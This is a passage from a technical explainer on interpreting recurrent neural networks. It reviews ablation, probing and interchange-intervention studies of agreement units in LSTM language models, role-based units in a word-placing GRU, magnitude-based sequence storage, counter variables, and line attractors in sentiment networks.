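While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, so the number units hold their values. When it turns negative after the verb, both effects reverse and the number units can take in a new value. In a GRU, a single positive weight into the update gate would produce both effects, much as the weight of -20 from unit 1 to unit 2 did in the hand-built example.

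The two number units also influence each other. The weights from each unit to the other's input and forget gates are positive, but the units have negative values when active, so each tends to close the other's gates. Lakretz and colleagues interpret this as mutual inhibition, which would help give the readout one clear signal.

The evidence that unit 1150 controls the number units is good but indirect. Its timing and weights fit, and the researchers identified it independently of the number units. But each gate also receives input from hundreds of other units, and no experiment changed only what unit 1150 sent to the number units. The original sweep ablated each unit in turn, and ablating unit 1150 did much less damage than ablating either number unit. Either other units help to set the same gates, or unit 1150 matters less than its weights suggest. A researcher could separate these possibilities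 by copying the value of unit 1150 from just after a verb into the middle of a sentence, and checking whether the number units then store the attractor's number.

### Number information that the sweep missed

No single ablation did much harm to the network's performance on short sentences such as "the boys greet", so the network must also carry number somewhere else. To find where, Lakretz and colleagues trained another probe on the network's activity at the subject, leaving out the two number units, and applied it to the activity at later words. They used only sentences in which the two nouns differed in number. The probe worked fairly well up to the word before the second noun. Around the second noun its predictions reversed, because the remaining units had switched to that noun's number.

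The researchers then found 10 of these short-range units in the second layer by looking for readout weights that separated singular from plural verbs. Ablating all 10 together reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating 10 random units. Ablating them one at a time had not revealed their role because the others could compensate.

This blind spot affects any search that removes one unit at a time. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports an example in a small feedforward network that classifies handwritten digits. For one class of digit, removing a certain pair of units made the network misclassify more than half of the images it had still classified correctly after losing either unit alone. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes another limit of ablation. Because the network learned its weights with the unit present,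 ablation shows how the trained network performs after a sudden loss, not whether the task requires such a unit.

Testing every combination of units would solve the problem of redundancy, but the number of combinations grows quickly with network size. A network with 1,300 hidden units has 844,350 pairs, before counting larger groups. A GRU with 16 has 120 pairs and 65,536 subsets in total, and a researcher can test them all if the test set is small. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tested all 64 subsets of a six-unit group in a much larger, non-recurrent language model. The group supports the choice of "an" before a vowel. Many combinations preserved the prediction, but removing several complementary units disrupted it badly. The units contributed unequally, so a list of single-unit effects would not have described well how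 the group worked.

### What remained unmapped

The account covers two long-range number units, one syntax unit and 10 short-range units. These 13 units are all in the second layer and make up 1% of the network. Lakretz and colleagues describe the three-unit core as the central part of the circuit and do not claim to have a complete diagram.

Several connections needed for a full diagram are missing. Nobody traced what makes unit 1150 rise at the subject and fall after the verb, or identified a specific role for the other syntax units. The connection analysis focused on the input and forget gates, so the source of the signal that opens the output gates before the verb is unknown. The researchers also noticed that the long-range number units almost always held the right number even when the network chose the wrong verb, so an accurate description of these units doesn't predict the network's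 mistakes. They suspected interference from the short-range units but left the question for later work.

Some of the algorithm may lie in the network's biases rather than its hidden units. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, studied the same network with a method that divides each verb's score into contributions from different sources. The contribution from the biases and initial state alone favoured the right verb in 98.8% of sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" and in none like "the boys near the car greet". The network therefore defaults to singular and needs information from the subject to choose a plural verb. When they removed every contribution involving the biases, accuracy on singular subjects with a plural attractor fell from 87.2% to 60.5%.

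The size of that drop is uncertain, because another way of dividing the credit gave 14.3% instead of 60.5%. Both methods found a drop, though, which fits the ablation results. Removing the plural unit reduced accuracy from 99.0% to 78.3% when both nouns were plural, while removing the singular unit reduced it by less than 10% when both were singular. A sweep over hidden units cannot find such a default, because it never changes the biases.

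### The same pattern in Italian, and a failure that it predicted

To test whether the result held beyond one network, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, repeated the sweep on 20 Italian LSTMs of the same size, which differed only in their random starting weights. They ranked the units by how much damage removing each one alone caused, then removed them cumulatively in that order, up to 10 units. For plural subjects with a singular attractor, average accuracy reached chance after two removals and eventually fell to about 10%, so the damaged networks chose singular verbs almost every time. The gate pattern recurred in 19 of the 20 networks. In seven of them, one unit stored both numbers, using opposite signs, whereas the English network used two units.

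Removing units in ranked order takes much less computation than testing all pairs, but it has the same weakness as the ranking. Two units that back each other up perfectly would rank near the bottom and never be tested.

In the Italian study, the researchers also used the partial diagram to predict a new failure. If the network can store only one grammatical number over a long distance, it should fail when a second long dependency sits inside the first, as in "the son that the girls near the father love avoids". When the network reaches "girls", it is already storing the number of "son". The network did worse than chance on the inner verb when the two subjects differed in number, mostly giving it the number of the outer subject. It made almost no errors when the two dependencies came one after the other. This supports the diagram more strongly than another successful ablation would, because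 the researchers derived the failure from the mechanism before testing it. However, they did not search for syntax units in Italian and only inferred that some must exist.

A decisive unit may also have more than one function. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) trained much smaller LSTMs on an artificial language with nested agreement. Ablating unit 23 brought accuracy on several outer verbs close to chance when the noun was singular, while no single ablation did so for the innermost verb. In sentences with three nested nouns, the value of unit 23 reflected the number of whichever noun the next verb had to match, so the label "stores the number of the subject" would be too narrow. The researchers also trained GRUs on this language but did not ablate them, so the result may not apply to GRUs.

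### Grammatical gender in French

Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, applied the sweep to gender instead of number. In "la robe avec le sac est bleue" ("the dress with the bag is blue"), the adjective must be feminine to match "robe", although the masculine "sac" is closer. A French noun's meaning usually doesn't indicate its gender, so the network has to learn it word by word. The researchers trained eight LSTMs, each with 1,300 hidden units, and tested adjectives and past participles at distances of up to 11 words.

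Sukumaran and colleagues also found a few decisive units, between one and five per network. Removing such units lowered accuracy by over 40% in some sentences with an attractor of the other gender. In the network they examined most closely, unit 870 mattered for plural nouns and unit 1098 for both singular and plural ones. Both became active at the noun and held its gender until the adjective or participle. The Italian study had found much the same for gender, where removing three units brought accuracy close to chance. The pattern holds across three languages and two grammatical features, although nearly all of this evidence comes from LSTMs of the same size, with two layers of 650 units each.

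The ablations damaged agreement with feminine nouns far more than with masculine ones. Sukumaran and colleagues connect this to the idea of a default gender and suggest that masculine gender may be spread over many units. Ablating one unit at a time can't distinguish such a distributed encoding from a default stored in the biases, because no single unit is essential in either case.

They also identified a syntax unit, number 958, and found that removing it mattered when there was an attractor or a longer distance to cover. But they did not report the connection weights from this unit to the gender units, and they list no syntax unit for at least six of the eight networks. The sweep found gender-storing units in every network, but the units that control them remain mostly unknown.

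## Four roles in a GRU that places a word at a chosen position

Lee and colleagues searched a trained GRU for units that store information and for the units that control them. They sorted the hidden units into four roles (storing, counting, triggering and outputting) and used the gate equations to explain how the triggering units release a stored word at the right moment.

### The network and its task

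The network is an encoder-decoder made of two GRUs. The encoder reads a line of text, and its final hidden state becomes the first hidden state of the decoder, which writes a new line one word at a time. At each step, the readout scores every word in a vocabulary of 20,000, and the decoder outputs the highest-scoring word, which becomes its next input. The network has no attention mechanism to give the decoder access to earlier encoder states, so everything the decoder gets from the encoder has to fit into one hidden state.

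Lee and colleagues trained the network on pairs of consecutive lines from the Gutenberg dataset and from song lyrics on Lyrics Freak. They added a random word from the output line, followed by its position there, to the end of each input line. If the input ends with "love 3", the third word of the output should be "love". No separator marks these two items as instructions, and the training loss gives the chosen word no extra weight. The trained network still put the word in the right place 98.5% of the time on one dataset and 98.1% on the other. An LSTM version reached 97.5%, and accuracy was 95.2% when the input specified several words at once.

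The task is harder than it looks because the decoder applies the same weights at every step. To put "love" third, those weights have to give it a low score at the first two steps and the highest score at the third. Only the hidden state and the previous word can change between steps, and the previous word hardly matters, since accuracy was still 98.0% when Lee and colleagues replaced all the decoder's inputs with random words. The hidden state therefore has to carry both the chosen word and the time left until it is due.

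Step numbers count from the end of the encoder. The network reads the chosen word at step -1 and its target position, T, at step 0, and it should output the word at step T. Most of the changes described below happen at step T-1.

### Propose, filter, overwrite

Lee and colleagues used a three-stage method to find the units for a role.

1. **Propose.** The researchers state a hypothesis, such as "some units store the word *love*", and train a linear classifier to tell hidden states that fit the description from those that don't. They reject the hypothesis if the accuracy is below 95%. Otherwise they apply recursive feature elimination, which repeatedly drops the units that contribute least to the classifier and retrains it on the rest.
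2. **Filter.** They score the remaining units with integrated gradients, using the probability of the chosen word at step T as the output, and discard those with low scores.
3. **Overwrite.** They replace the values of the surviving units and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

Each stage helps prevent a different mistake. The classifier prevents a search for information that the hidden state doesn't contain. The filter removes units that the classifier uses but the network doesn't, like the last-digit unit in the hand-built GRU. Overwriting can reveal that a unit is mislabeled even if it affects the output. A unit may vary with the count but affect the output for an unrelated reason.

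The proposal stage is the least reliable. The 95% refers to accuracy on the classifier's own training examples, which is easy to reach when one class is rare. If each of 50 words supplied an equal share of the examples, a classifier that always answered "some other word" would be right 98% of the time. A false hypothesis that passes this way should fail later, but a unit missed at this stage is not reconsidered, so Lee and colleagues recommend a lenient selection. Even so, feature elimination can discard a working backup, because a classifier needs only one of two units that carry the same signal.

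The number of units selected also depends on how the network was trained. *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks* (2019) selected "functional groups" in other encoder-decoder networks, stopping once the group gave 95% of the accuracy available from all units. Ordinary networks needed 35 units on average, while networks given extra guidance in training needed only two. The study looked at the strength of the selected units' weights to check that those units mattered. Overwriting is a better check in a GRU because a strong weight may have no effect while a gate is closed.

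The table gives the overwriting results for three of the roles. For storing units, the figures are the percentage of runs in which the chosen word still appeared in the right place. For the other two roles, they are the percentage of runs in which the word appeared at the predicted new position.

| Units | New values | Prediction | Lyrics Freak | Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing | 0 at step T-1 | word lost | 10.7 | 20.0 |
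| Storing | own values one step earlier | no change | 87.9 | 83.3 |
| Counting | own values 1 step earlier | 1 step late | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Counting | own values 2 steps earlier | 2 steps late | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Counting | own values 3 steps earlier | 3 steps late | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| Triggering | values from T-1 | 1 step early | 99.8 | 94.2 |
| Triggering | values from T-1 | 2 steps early | 96.4 | 93.0 |
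| Triggering | values from T-1 | 3 steps early | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| Triggering | values from T-1 | 4 steps early | 84.1 | 90.4 |

### Storing units hold the word

For each word, between 15% and 25% of the hidden units store its identity, and these units are the same for every target position. Their values barely change from when the network reads the word until step T-1. Lee and colleagues showed this by plotting these units for ten common words, with 500 examples of each.

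Setting the storing units to 0 just before the word was due cut accuracy to 10.7% and 20.0%, so the network depends on them, but this doesn't establish that they store the word. Zeroing up to a quarter of the units could lower accuracy a lot whatever they encode. Lakretz and colleagues compared their syntax units with random groups of the same size, but the main text gives no such comparison here. Replacing the units' values with the pattern stored for a different word, an interchange intervention, would be a more specific test.

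The second storing test measures how constant the stored values are by replacing them with the values from one step earlier. If they were fixed, this would change nothing. Accuracy remained high but was 10 to 15 points below that of the intact network, so the stored values probably drift a little, which sometimes causes errors.

### Counting units measure the time left

To find the counting units, Lee and colleagues labelled each hidden state with the number of steps left. Step 3 of a run with target position 5 and step 4 of a run with target position 6 both get the label 2. For each word, about 20% of the units rose or fell steadily throughout the wait.

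The rising units drop sharply when the network reads the position, and the drop is larger for later positions. They then climb at a roughly constant rate towards the same high value for every position, so the starting value sets the length of the wait. For example, a unit that starts at -0.9 for position 13 and has to reach 0.9 by step 12 would climb 0.15 per step. For position 5 it would have only four steps to climb, so it would start at 0.3. The falling units do the same in the opposite direction.

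The counting test is the most convincing of the three because it predicts exactly when the word will appear. Lee and colleagues set the counting units back to their values from one, two or three steps earlier and left all other units alone. In at least 98.9% of cases, the word appeared exactly that many steps late. In the illustration, setting the unit back two steps lowers its value by 0.3, and the unit takes two more steps to regain that amount.

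This result also suggests that the counting units advance mainly from their own values. If they only copied a count that other units held, the next update would have restored the right value, and the output would not have been two or three steps late.

The main text doesn't explain what makes the units climb at a constant rate. Rearranging the last GRU equation gives the change in a unit at each step:

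```
h_t - h_{t-1} = (1 - z_t) × (c_t - h_{t-1})
```

If the gate and the candidate were constant, the steps would shrink as the unit approached the candidate. With a gate of 0.9 and a candidate of 1, a unit starting at -0.9 would gain 0.19 at the first step but only 0.06 at the twelfth. The gate or the candidate has to change as the count advances for the climb to be even, presumably through recurrent connections among the counting units. Lee and colleagues say that a well-trained decoder can achieve this easily, but a complete diagram would have to show which weights are responsible. The delay test can't distinguish an even climb from an uneven one, because both would take a fixed number of steps from each starting value.

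Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which LSTMs learned to count much more easily than GRUs, whose units mostly changed irregularly. They suggest that a GRU can count with a group of units even when no single unit follows the count closely. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) found a similar countdown in recurrent networks that had to output as many tokens as they had read. These networks kept a single count variable that rose during reading and fell during output, with 0 marking the end. The GRU's countdown also ends at a fixed value, but the GRU sets its count in one step when it reads the position, while these networks build theirs up one token at a time.

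### Triggering units release the word

Another 15% to 25% of the units change abruptly at step T-1, one step before the word appears. Lee and colleagues found these triggering units with a classifier that distinguished the hidden state at T-1 from earlier ones. To test the units, they copied their values from step 5 into steps 4, 3, 2 and 1 in runs with target position 6. The word should then have appeared one to four steps early, and it did in 84.1% to 99.8% of cases.

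The counting units were still rising in these runs, so the triggering units, which come after them in the causal chain, can release the word before the count is finished. The success rate fell as the copy was made earlier, especially on the lyrics, possibly because the unfinished counting units partly counteracted the early release.

The test doesn't establish that the triggering units carry only timing, because the copied values came from a run with the same word and could also have contained part of its identity. Copying values from a run with a different word would test this. If the units carry only timing, the network should output the stored word early, not the word from the other run.

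A diagram also needs to show the trigger's timing carefully. Lee and colleagues describe the counting units as reaching their extreme values and activating the triggering units at step T-1. But a GRU computes all its new values from the previous hidden state, so a unit that switches at T-1 can only be responding to counting values from T-2. For position 1, T-1 is step 0, when the network reads the position, so there is no countdown and the position itself has to set the triggering units.

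### Outputting units carry the word to the readout

At step T, about 20% of the units produce most of the chosen word's score. These outputting units have the largest products of value and readout weight for that word, so finding them doesn't require a classifier. Their values tend to be close to -1 or 1, the ends of the range.

Lee and colleagues set these units to 0 just before the readout, and accuracy fell to almost 0%. When they instead set all the other units to 0, about 80% of the network, accuracy was 99.9%. The drop in the first test is partly due to how the units were selected, because removing the largest contributions to a score is bound to lower it. The second test is more useful because it shows that about a fifth of the units is enough for the final calculation at step T. It covers only that calculation, since the other units had already contributed in earlier steps.

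### How the gates connect the groups

The gate equations explain how the triggering units could pass the word from the storing units to the outputting units. Lee and colleagues first simplified the equations by removing the inputs and the biases, so every gate and candidate depended only on the old hidden state. The test with random input words supports removing the inputs, at least as a source of timing information. That test left the biases in place, so it doesn't support removing them, and biases contributed to the default answer in the LSTM language model.

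For an outputting unit o, the simplified equations at step T are as follows, where the sum runs over all sending units s:

```
change:      h_T[o] - h_{T-1}[o] = (1 - z_T[o]) × (c_T[o] - h_{T-1}[o])
candidate:   c_T[o] = tanh( Σ_s U[o,s] × r_T[s] × h_{T-1}[s] )
```

The argument has three steps.

1. The word must appear at step T but not at T-1, so the outputting units have to change a great deal between the two. The first equation allows a large change only if their update gates are low and their candidates are far from their old values.
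2. The new values have to depend on which word the network stored. A storing unit affects the candidate through the product U × r × h, which is close to 0 when its reset gate is close to 0. The storing units therefore need high reset gates.
3. Something has to produce both conditions at the right moment. Lee and colleagues proposed that the triggering units do this, lowering the update gates of the outputting units and raising the reset gates of the storing units.

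To test the third step, they kept only the triggering units in the hidden state at T-1 and calculated the weighted sums that the update gates of the outputting units would receive. The sums were negative, which pushes those gates towards 0. They also tried removing only the triggering units. For the word "i", the two gates changed as follows.

| Average gate value for "i" | Triggering units present | Triggering units masked |
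|---|---|---|
| Update gate of outputting units | 0.067 | 0.410 |
| Reset gate of storing units | 0.860 | 0.594 |

Inverting σ shows how much of each gate's setting came from the triggering units. Average gate values of 0.067 and 0.410 correspond to sums of about -2.63 and -0.36, so the triggering units supplied about 86% of the signal. For the reset gates, the sums are 1.82 and 0.38, which gives about 79%. These percentages are rough because they treat a group average as a single unit's value, but they agree with the claim that the triggering units mostly determine the gates' settings.

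The masked figures still don't show what the gates do during the wait. Lee and colleagues note that before T-1 the triggering units also help keep the word from appearing too early. Their values during the wait may therefore hold the gates in the opposite position, which setting them to 0 would not reproduce. The gate values at step T-2, with nothing masked, would be a better comparison. The figures also cover only the gates, so they don't show how often the network's output would be wrong if the triggering units lost only these two connections.

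This account applies to GRUs whose reset gates scale the sending units, as in Lee and colleagues' equations. In PyTorch's GRU, the word would have to pass through the reset gates of the outputting units instead.

### How much of the network the map covers

Together, the four roles describe an algorithm. The network stores the word and sets a countdown based on the chosen position. When the countdown ends, the path from storage to output opens. The evidence for the links between these steps varies.

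| Link | Evidence in the main text |
|---|---|
| Position sets the counting units | recorded values for different positions |
| Counting units advance themselves | delay test; weights not traced |
| Counting units activate triggering units | timing and delay test; weights not traced |
| Triggering units lower the outputting units' update gates | weights and masking |
| Triggering units raise the storing units' reset gates | weights and masking |
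| Storing units set the outputting units' candidates | inferred from the equations and the zeroing test |
| Outputting units determine the word | readout weights; zeroing and keep-only tests |

Only the two links from the triggering units have a gate-level account. The link from counting to triggering, where a gradual increase becomes an abrupt switch, is the least explained. A complete diagram would have to show which weights create that threshold and why it falls at the right value.

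The map also covers only part of the network's behaviour. Lee and colleagues analysed the 50 most common words, which make up 48% of the data but only 0.25% of the vocabulary, and positions 1 to 13, which make up 75% of the data. Depending on how these overlap, between 23% and 48% of the examples have both an analysed word and an analysed position. The four roles also don't explain how the network generates the rest of the line.

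Even for a single word, some hidden units have no role. The four groups' shares add up to between 70% and 90% of the hidden units, but some units are counted twice because they store the word until T-1 and then help to output it at T, so more than the remaining 10% to 30% have no role. The main text reports no test that keeps all four groups together and disables all other units throughout the decoder's run. The keep-only test comes closest, but it applies only to the readout at step T. Separate tests of each group can all succeed even if the network also depends on units outside the map.

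The number of roles is partly the researchers' choice. The first author's master's thesis, Lee (2020), divided the units of a GRU autoencoder into only two groups, storage units and count-down units. An autoencoder has to reproduce its input, so it must put every word in the right position. The 2023 paper adds two roles that make the moment of release explicit, and a finer division might split the groups again.

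A bigger difficulty is that each word has its own four groups, so the same unit might help to store "love" and to count down for "you". A researcher who has identified one storing unit needs to say which word it stores, and can't assume it does the same job in other runs.

Separate counting groups would help when the input specifies several words, because each word could have its own countdown. But the differences between groups may also come from the selection method. If many units count for every word, feature elimination could keep a different subset each time and make one shared counter look like 50 separate ones. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, 2026) reports a common countdown mechanism in large language models, which have a different architecture. In Lee and colleagues' network, a researcher could test for sharing by setting back the counting units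 selected for one word during a run with another. If this delayed the other word by the predicted amount, it would show that the two words use the same counter, at least in part, and would make the diagram much smaller.

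## GRUs that do not store their variables in single units

In the word-placing GRU, a group of whole hidden units performed each role. Other GRUs spread each variable over many units and reuse the same units for several variables, so most units can't be clearly labeled. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, by Csordás, Potts and colleagues, compared GRUs of six sizes on one task and found that the right components to use in a circuit diagram depended on the network's size.

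The usual alternative to a unit is a direction, a fixed weighted combination of units such as 0.6 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2. Its value at each step is a single number, like a unit's value. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Several directions together span a subspace.

### Three hypotheses about a GRU that repeats a sequence

The networks read between one and nine random tokens from a set of 30, then a start marker, and then had to output the same tokens in order. During output, each network received its previous output token as its next input. Csordás and colleagues trained five networks of each size. Those with 48 units repeated 95% of sequences exactly, those with 64 units repeated 97%, and the larger ones made almost no errors.

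After the GRU reads the input, its hidden state has to contain the whole sequence. The unigram hypothesis is that each position has its own subspace, so some directions hold the first token, others the second, and so on. The researchers tested this with a variant of distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions to copy in an interchange intervention while the GRU's weights stay fixed.

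1. A rotation matrix re-expresses the hidden state in new coordinates, each of which is the value of one direction.
2. A second matrix assigns each new coordinate to one position in the sequence, or to none.
3. The method copies the coordinates for the chosen positions from one run into another and rotates the result back.
4. The GRU continues from the edited state. The method compares the output with the predicted sequence and adjusts both matrices to reduce the error.

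For example, copying positions 1 and 3 from the run "b 4 a 1" into the run "x d y c" should make the network output "b d a c".

Under the bigram hypothesis, the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. For "b d a c", these are b-d, d-a and a-c. The network receives its last output as input, so after "d" it can find the pair that begins with "d" and output "a". Pairs alone can't handle repeated tokens, since after "b" in "b d b c" the next token could be "d" or "c". The test is the same, except that changing a token in the middle of a sequence requires copying two pairs.

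The third hypothesis is that the network stores the tokens at all positions in the same directions, with earlier tokens at a larger magnitude. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the outermost token to reach the next one. The table shows the percentage of successful interventions.

| Hypothesis | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
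| Unigram | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Bigram | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Networks of the two largest sizes have a subspace for each position. With 256 units, the network has subspaces for pairs but mostly not for single tokens. At 48 and 64 units, both subspace searches fail almost completely.

A failed search could mean that the method doesn't work on small networks. To check, the researchers trained 64-unit GRUs that received a blank input during output instead of their previous token. The bigram search succeeded on these networks 95% of the time, so it can find subspaces in a network of that size when they exist.

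### Storing position by magnitude

The update gates gave a clue to how the small networks work. In a 1,024-unit network, the gates of different units closed sharply at different positions, so separate sets of units each held a different token. In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and together, so the factor (1 - z), which scales each new candidate state, shrank from one token to the next.

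A constructed example with two units and two tokens shows how this can store an order. Token A adds to unit 1 and token B adds to unit 2. Whichever token comes first adds 0.5, and the other adds 0.2. The ratio of 0.4 is the same as in a toy network that Csordás and colleagues built.

| Sequence | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 minus unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| A B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
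| B A | 0.2 | 0.5 | -0.3 |
| B B | 0 | 0.7 | -0.7 |

The readout chooses the token whose unit has the larger value. The network then receives that token as input and subtracts 0.5 from that token's unit. For the sequence A B, the network outputs A from the state (0.5, 0.2), subtracts 0.5 to leave (0, 0.2), and then outputs B. For A A, it outputs A from the state (0.7, 0), subtracts 0.5 to leave (0.2, 0), and then outputs A again.

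Neither unit has an accurate simple label. Unit 1 also responds to an A in second place, so "stores the first token" is wrong, and "stores A" leaves out the position. A direction can reveal the first token but not the second. The last column of the table is positive when the first token is A and negative when it is B. But the second token is A at 0.7 and -0.3 and B at 0.3 and -0.7, so no threshold separates A from B. All four states lie on one straight line, so no other direction can separate them either.

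Interchange interventions also fail. Suppose a researcher wants to replace only the first token of A B with the first token of a source run on B A. The output should be B B.

- Copying unit 1 gives (0.2, 0.2), a tie.
- Copying unit 2 gives (0.5, 0.5), also a tie.
- Copying both gives B A, which changes the second token too.
- Copying any other single direction fails because unit 2 would have to exceed unit 1 by more than 0.5 to produce B twice, and no such copy can raise the difference above 0.3.

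The edit that works subtracts 0.5 from unit 1 and adds 0.5 to unit 2, which gives (0, 0.7), the state for B B. To change the second token of A B instead, the researcher adds 0.2 to unit 1 and subtracts 0.2 from unit 2, which gives the state for A A. Both edits move the state along the same line, and the size of the move determines which position changes.

Csordás and colleagues used the same idea to test trained networks. They learned one vector for each token and a scale for each position j, and replaced a token by adding the scaled difference between two vectors:

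```
s_j = g ⊙ γ^j + β·j + b
edited state = h + s_j ⊙ (new token's vector - old token's vector)
```

The vectors g, γ, β and b each have one learned number per hidden unit. On 64-unit networks, this edit succeeded 87% of the time. When the researchers fixed γ and β at 1, which removed the learned change in scale with position, the success rate fell to 21%.

Longer sequences work the same way if each scale is less than half the previous one, because all later tokens together then add less than the current one. With a ratio of 0.4, the ninth token enters at about 0.07% of the first token's scale. Numerical precision must eventually limit the sequence length, although the networks still learned this scheme with 16-bit numbers.

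In the 64-unit networks, a standard linear probe recovered 1% of the stored sequences and a standard small feedforward probe recovered 4%. A probe that subtracted each token before reading the next recovered 97%. Low probe accuracy can therefore mean that the probe has the wrong form, even when the hidden state contains everything the task requires.

The onion edit also works on the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position, so its success does not by itself show that a network uses magnitude storage. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a mixture of decay rates can imitate gates that close one after another. The case for magnitude storage in the small networks depends on three findings together: the gates close in unison, both subspace searches fail, and the edit succeeds.

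Magnitude may be only part of the code. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) studied an LSTM that repeats English words one speech sound at a time. They compared the onion edit with one in which each sound's direction also turns steadily with position. Adding the rotation raised the success rate from 63% to 72% on edits that turned a real word into an invented one, with most of the gain at later positions. The search for a separate subspace for each position never succeeded on these edits. The result comes from a single LSTM, but the same comparison in small GRUs could show whether rotation explains some of the 13% to 17% of edits that fail there.

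### Searching for a program's counter

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, by Grant, Goodman and McClelland, applied distributed alignment search to the networks whose countdown resembled the word-placing GRU's. These networks read up to 20 tokens and then output the same number of tokens. The researchers wrote short programs for the task and tested whether a subspace of the network behaved like a variable in one of them.

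The Up-Down program describes that countdown with two variables. Count goes up by 1 for each token read and down by 1 for each token produced, and Phase records whether the network is reading or producing. The Up-Up program keeps separate counts of tokens read and tokens produced, and stops when they are equal.

The programs specify what should happen after a copy. Suppose one run has read one token and produced one, so its Count is 0 and it should stop, while another run has read three tokens. Copying the second run's Count into the first should make the first produce three more tokens and then stop. Grant and colleagues trained each search on 10,000 such pairs and scored it on new ones, counting a trial as correct only if every token determined by the program was correct. They call the percentage of correct trials interchange intervention accuracy.

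The task had three versions. In one, the network reads three kinds of token and produces a fourth. In another, it reads one kind and produces a different one. In the third, it reads and produces the same token. All the networks solved their task more than 99% of the time. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy in percent. The looser search allows the directions for different variables to overlap, whereas a rotation keeps them at right angles.

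| Network and search | Variable | Three kinds to read | One kind to read | Same token for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, rotation | Count | 94.6 | 90.8 | 37.0 |
| GRU, rotation | Tokens read | 48.1 | 60.6 | 25.0 |
| GRU, rotation | Tokens produced | 41.7 | 47.7 | 40.2 |
| GRU, looser search | Count | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| GRU, looser search | Tokens read | 91.7 | 98.4 | 97.4 |
| GRU, looser search | Tokens produced | 92.2 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
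| LSTM, rotation | Count | 99.3 | 98.9 | 95.8 |

The LSTMs give the closest matches, and their rotation score for Count reaches 99.3%. For GRUs with different tokens for reading and producing, the match is good but approximate. In the version with three kinds of token, copying failed more often when the counts were large or far apart, which suggests that the GRUs store quantities on a continuous scale, whereas the program uses exact whole numbers.

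For GRUs that read and produce the same token, neither program matches under rotation. A plot of one network's hidden states suggests why. The state moved along a line during reading, jumped back to the start of a parallel line, and then moved in the same direction at a speed that depended on the count. This network appears to use a fixed start and a variable speed, whereas the counting units of the word-placing GRU had a variable start and a fixed speed. Grant and colleagues wrote a third program based on the plot, but it scored only 58.1% under rotation, which shows that an algorithm inferred from a clear plot still needs an intervention test.

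Both original programs score high under the looser search, so the scores don't show which one describes the network. The two programs are closely related because Count is the number of tokens read minus the number produced, and a search that allows overlapping directions can construct either version from the other. But the third program fits less well, reaching only 72.2% on the GRUs with three kinds of token to read.

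Copying individual units worked much worse than copying a direction. In a 20-unit LSTM, two units followed the count closely, but copying both transferred it in only 39.9% of trials, and the errors showed no consistent pattern. In an LSTM of the same size, copying a single direction found by the looser search transferred the count in 82.6% of trials. The two units contained the count, but much of the information the network used was stored elsewhere.

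A good score leaves much of the circuit diagram unfinished. In the 128-unit networks, each search could copy either 16 or 64 directions, so a "Count subspace" may take up half of the hidden state. Grant and colleagues also searched for Count and Phase separately, so the two subspaces may not be distinct. The scores also don't show which weights add 1 at each token.

### A line of fixed points in sentiment networks

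An earlier approach describes how the whole hidden state moves, without first choosing units or subspaces. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied it to GRUs, LSTMs and two simpler kinds of recurrent network in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. The networks classified reviews as positive or negative.

The analysis begins with fixed points, hidden states that stay the same from one step to the next when there is no input. A GRU unit keeps its value if its update gate is 1 or its candidate equals its old value, and at a fixed point this holds for every unit. The researchers found approximate fixed points by starting from states the network had visited and adjusting them to minimise the change over one step.

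The roughly 500 fixed points found in each network lay close to a single curve, an arrangement called a line attractor. If the network's state is pushed off the line, it returns within a few steps, but if it is pushed along the line, it stays in its new position.

The sentiment networks kept a running total of positive and negative words as the state's position along the line. Positive words pushed the state towards one end, negative words pushed it towards the other, and neutral words had little effect. The readout weights pointed along the line, so the final position determined the answer.

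To measure how long the total lasts, Maheswaranathan and colleagues approximated the network near each fixed point with linear equations. In this approximation, each pattern of activity shrinks by a constant factor λ per step, and the time constant 1/|ln λ| is the number of steps it takes to fall to 37% of its size. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest pattern had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100. After 175 words, the average length of a review, about 84% of the slowest pattern would remain, compared with 17% of a pattern with a time constant of 100 words.

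The line attractor explains what the network stores and how words change it, even though individual units of the LSTM showed no readable pattern. The account is still incomplete, because the linear approximation had an error of about 10% at each step, and these errors built up, so the linear version classified reviews far worse than the LSTM.

A running total also ignores word order, so it can't explain how a network might handle "not bad". The GRU was right on 95.8% of Yelp reviews, compared with 93.4% for a simple classifier that ignores order, so some of the GRU's performance there probably comes from an unidentified mechanism. On IMDB film reviews, the simple classifier did slightly better than the GRU. The study also doesn't report moving the state along the line and checking whether the answer changed as predicted, which would test more directly whether the network uses the line.

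### When single units are the better parts

Single units can still be a good choice for describing a network. Overwriting whole units produced the predicted delays in the word-placing GRU, and two units carried most of the long-distance information in the LSTM language model. Even in the repeat task, the gates of the 1,024-unit networks froze separate sets of units at different positions, so a list of units may describe those networks well.

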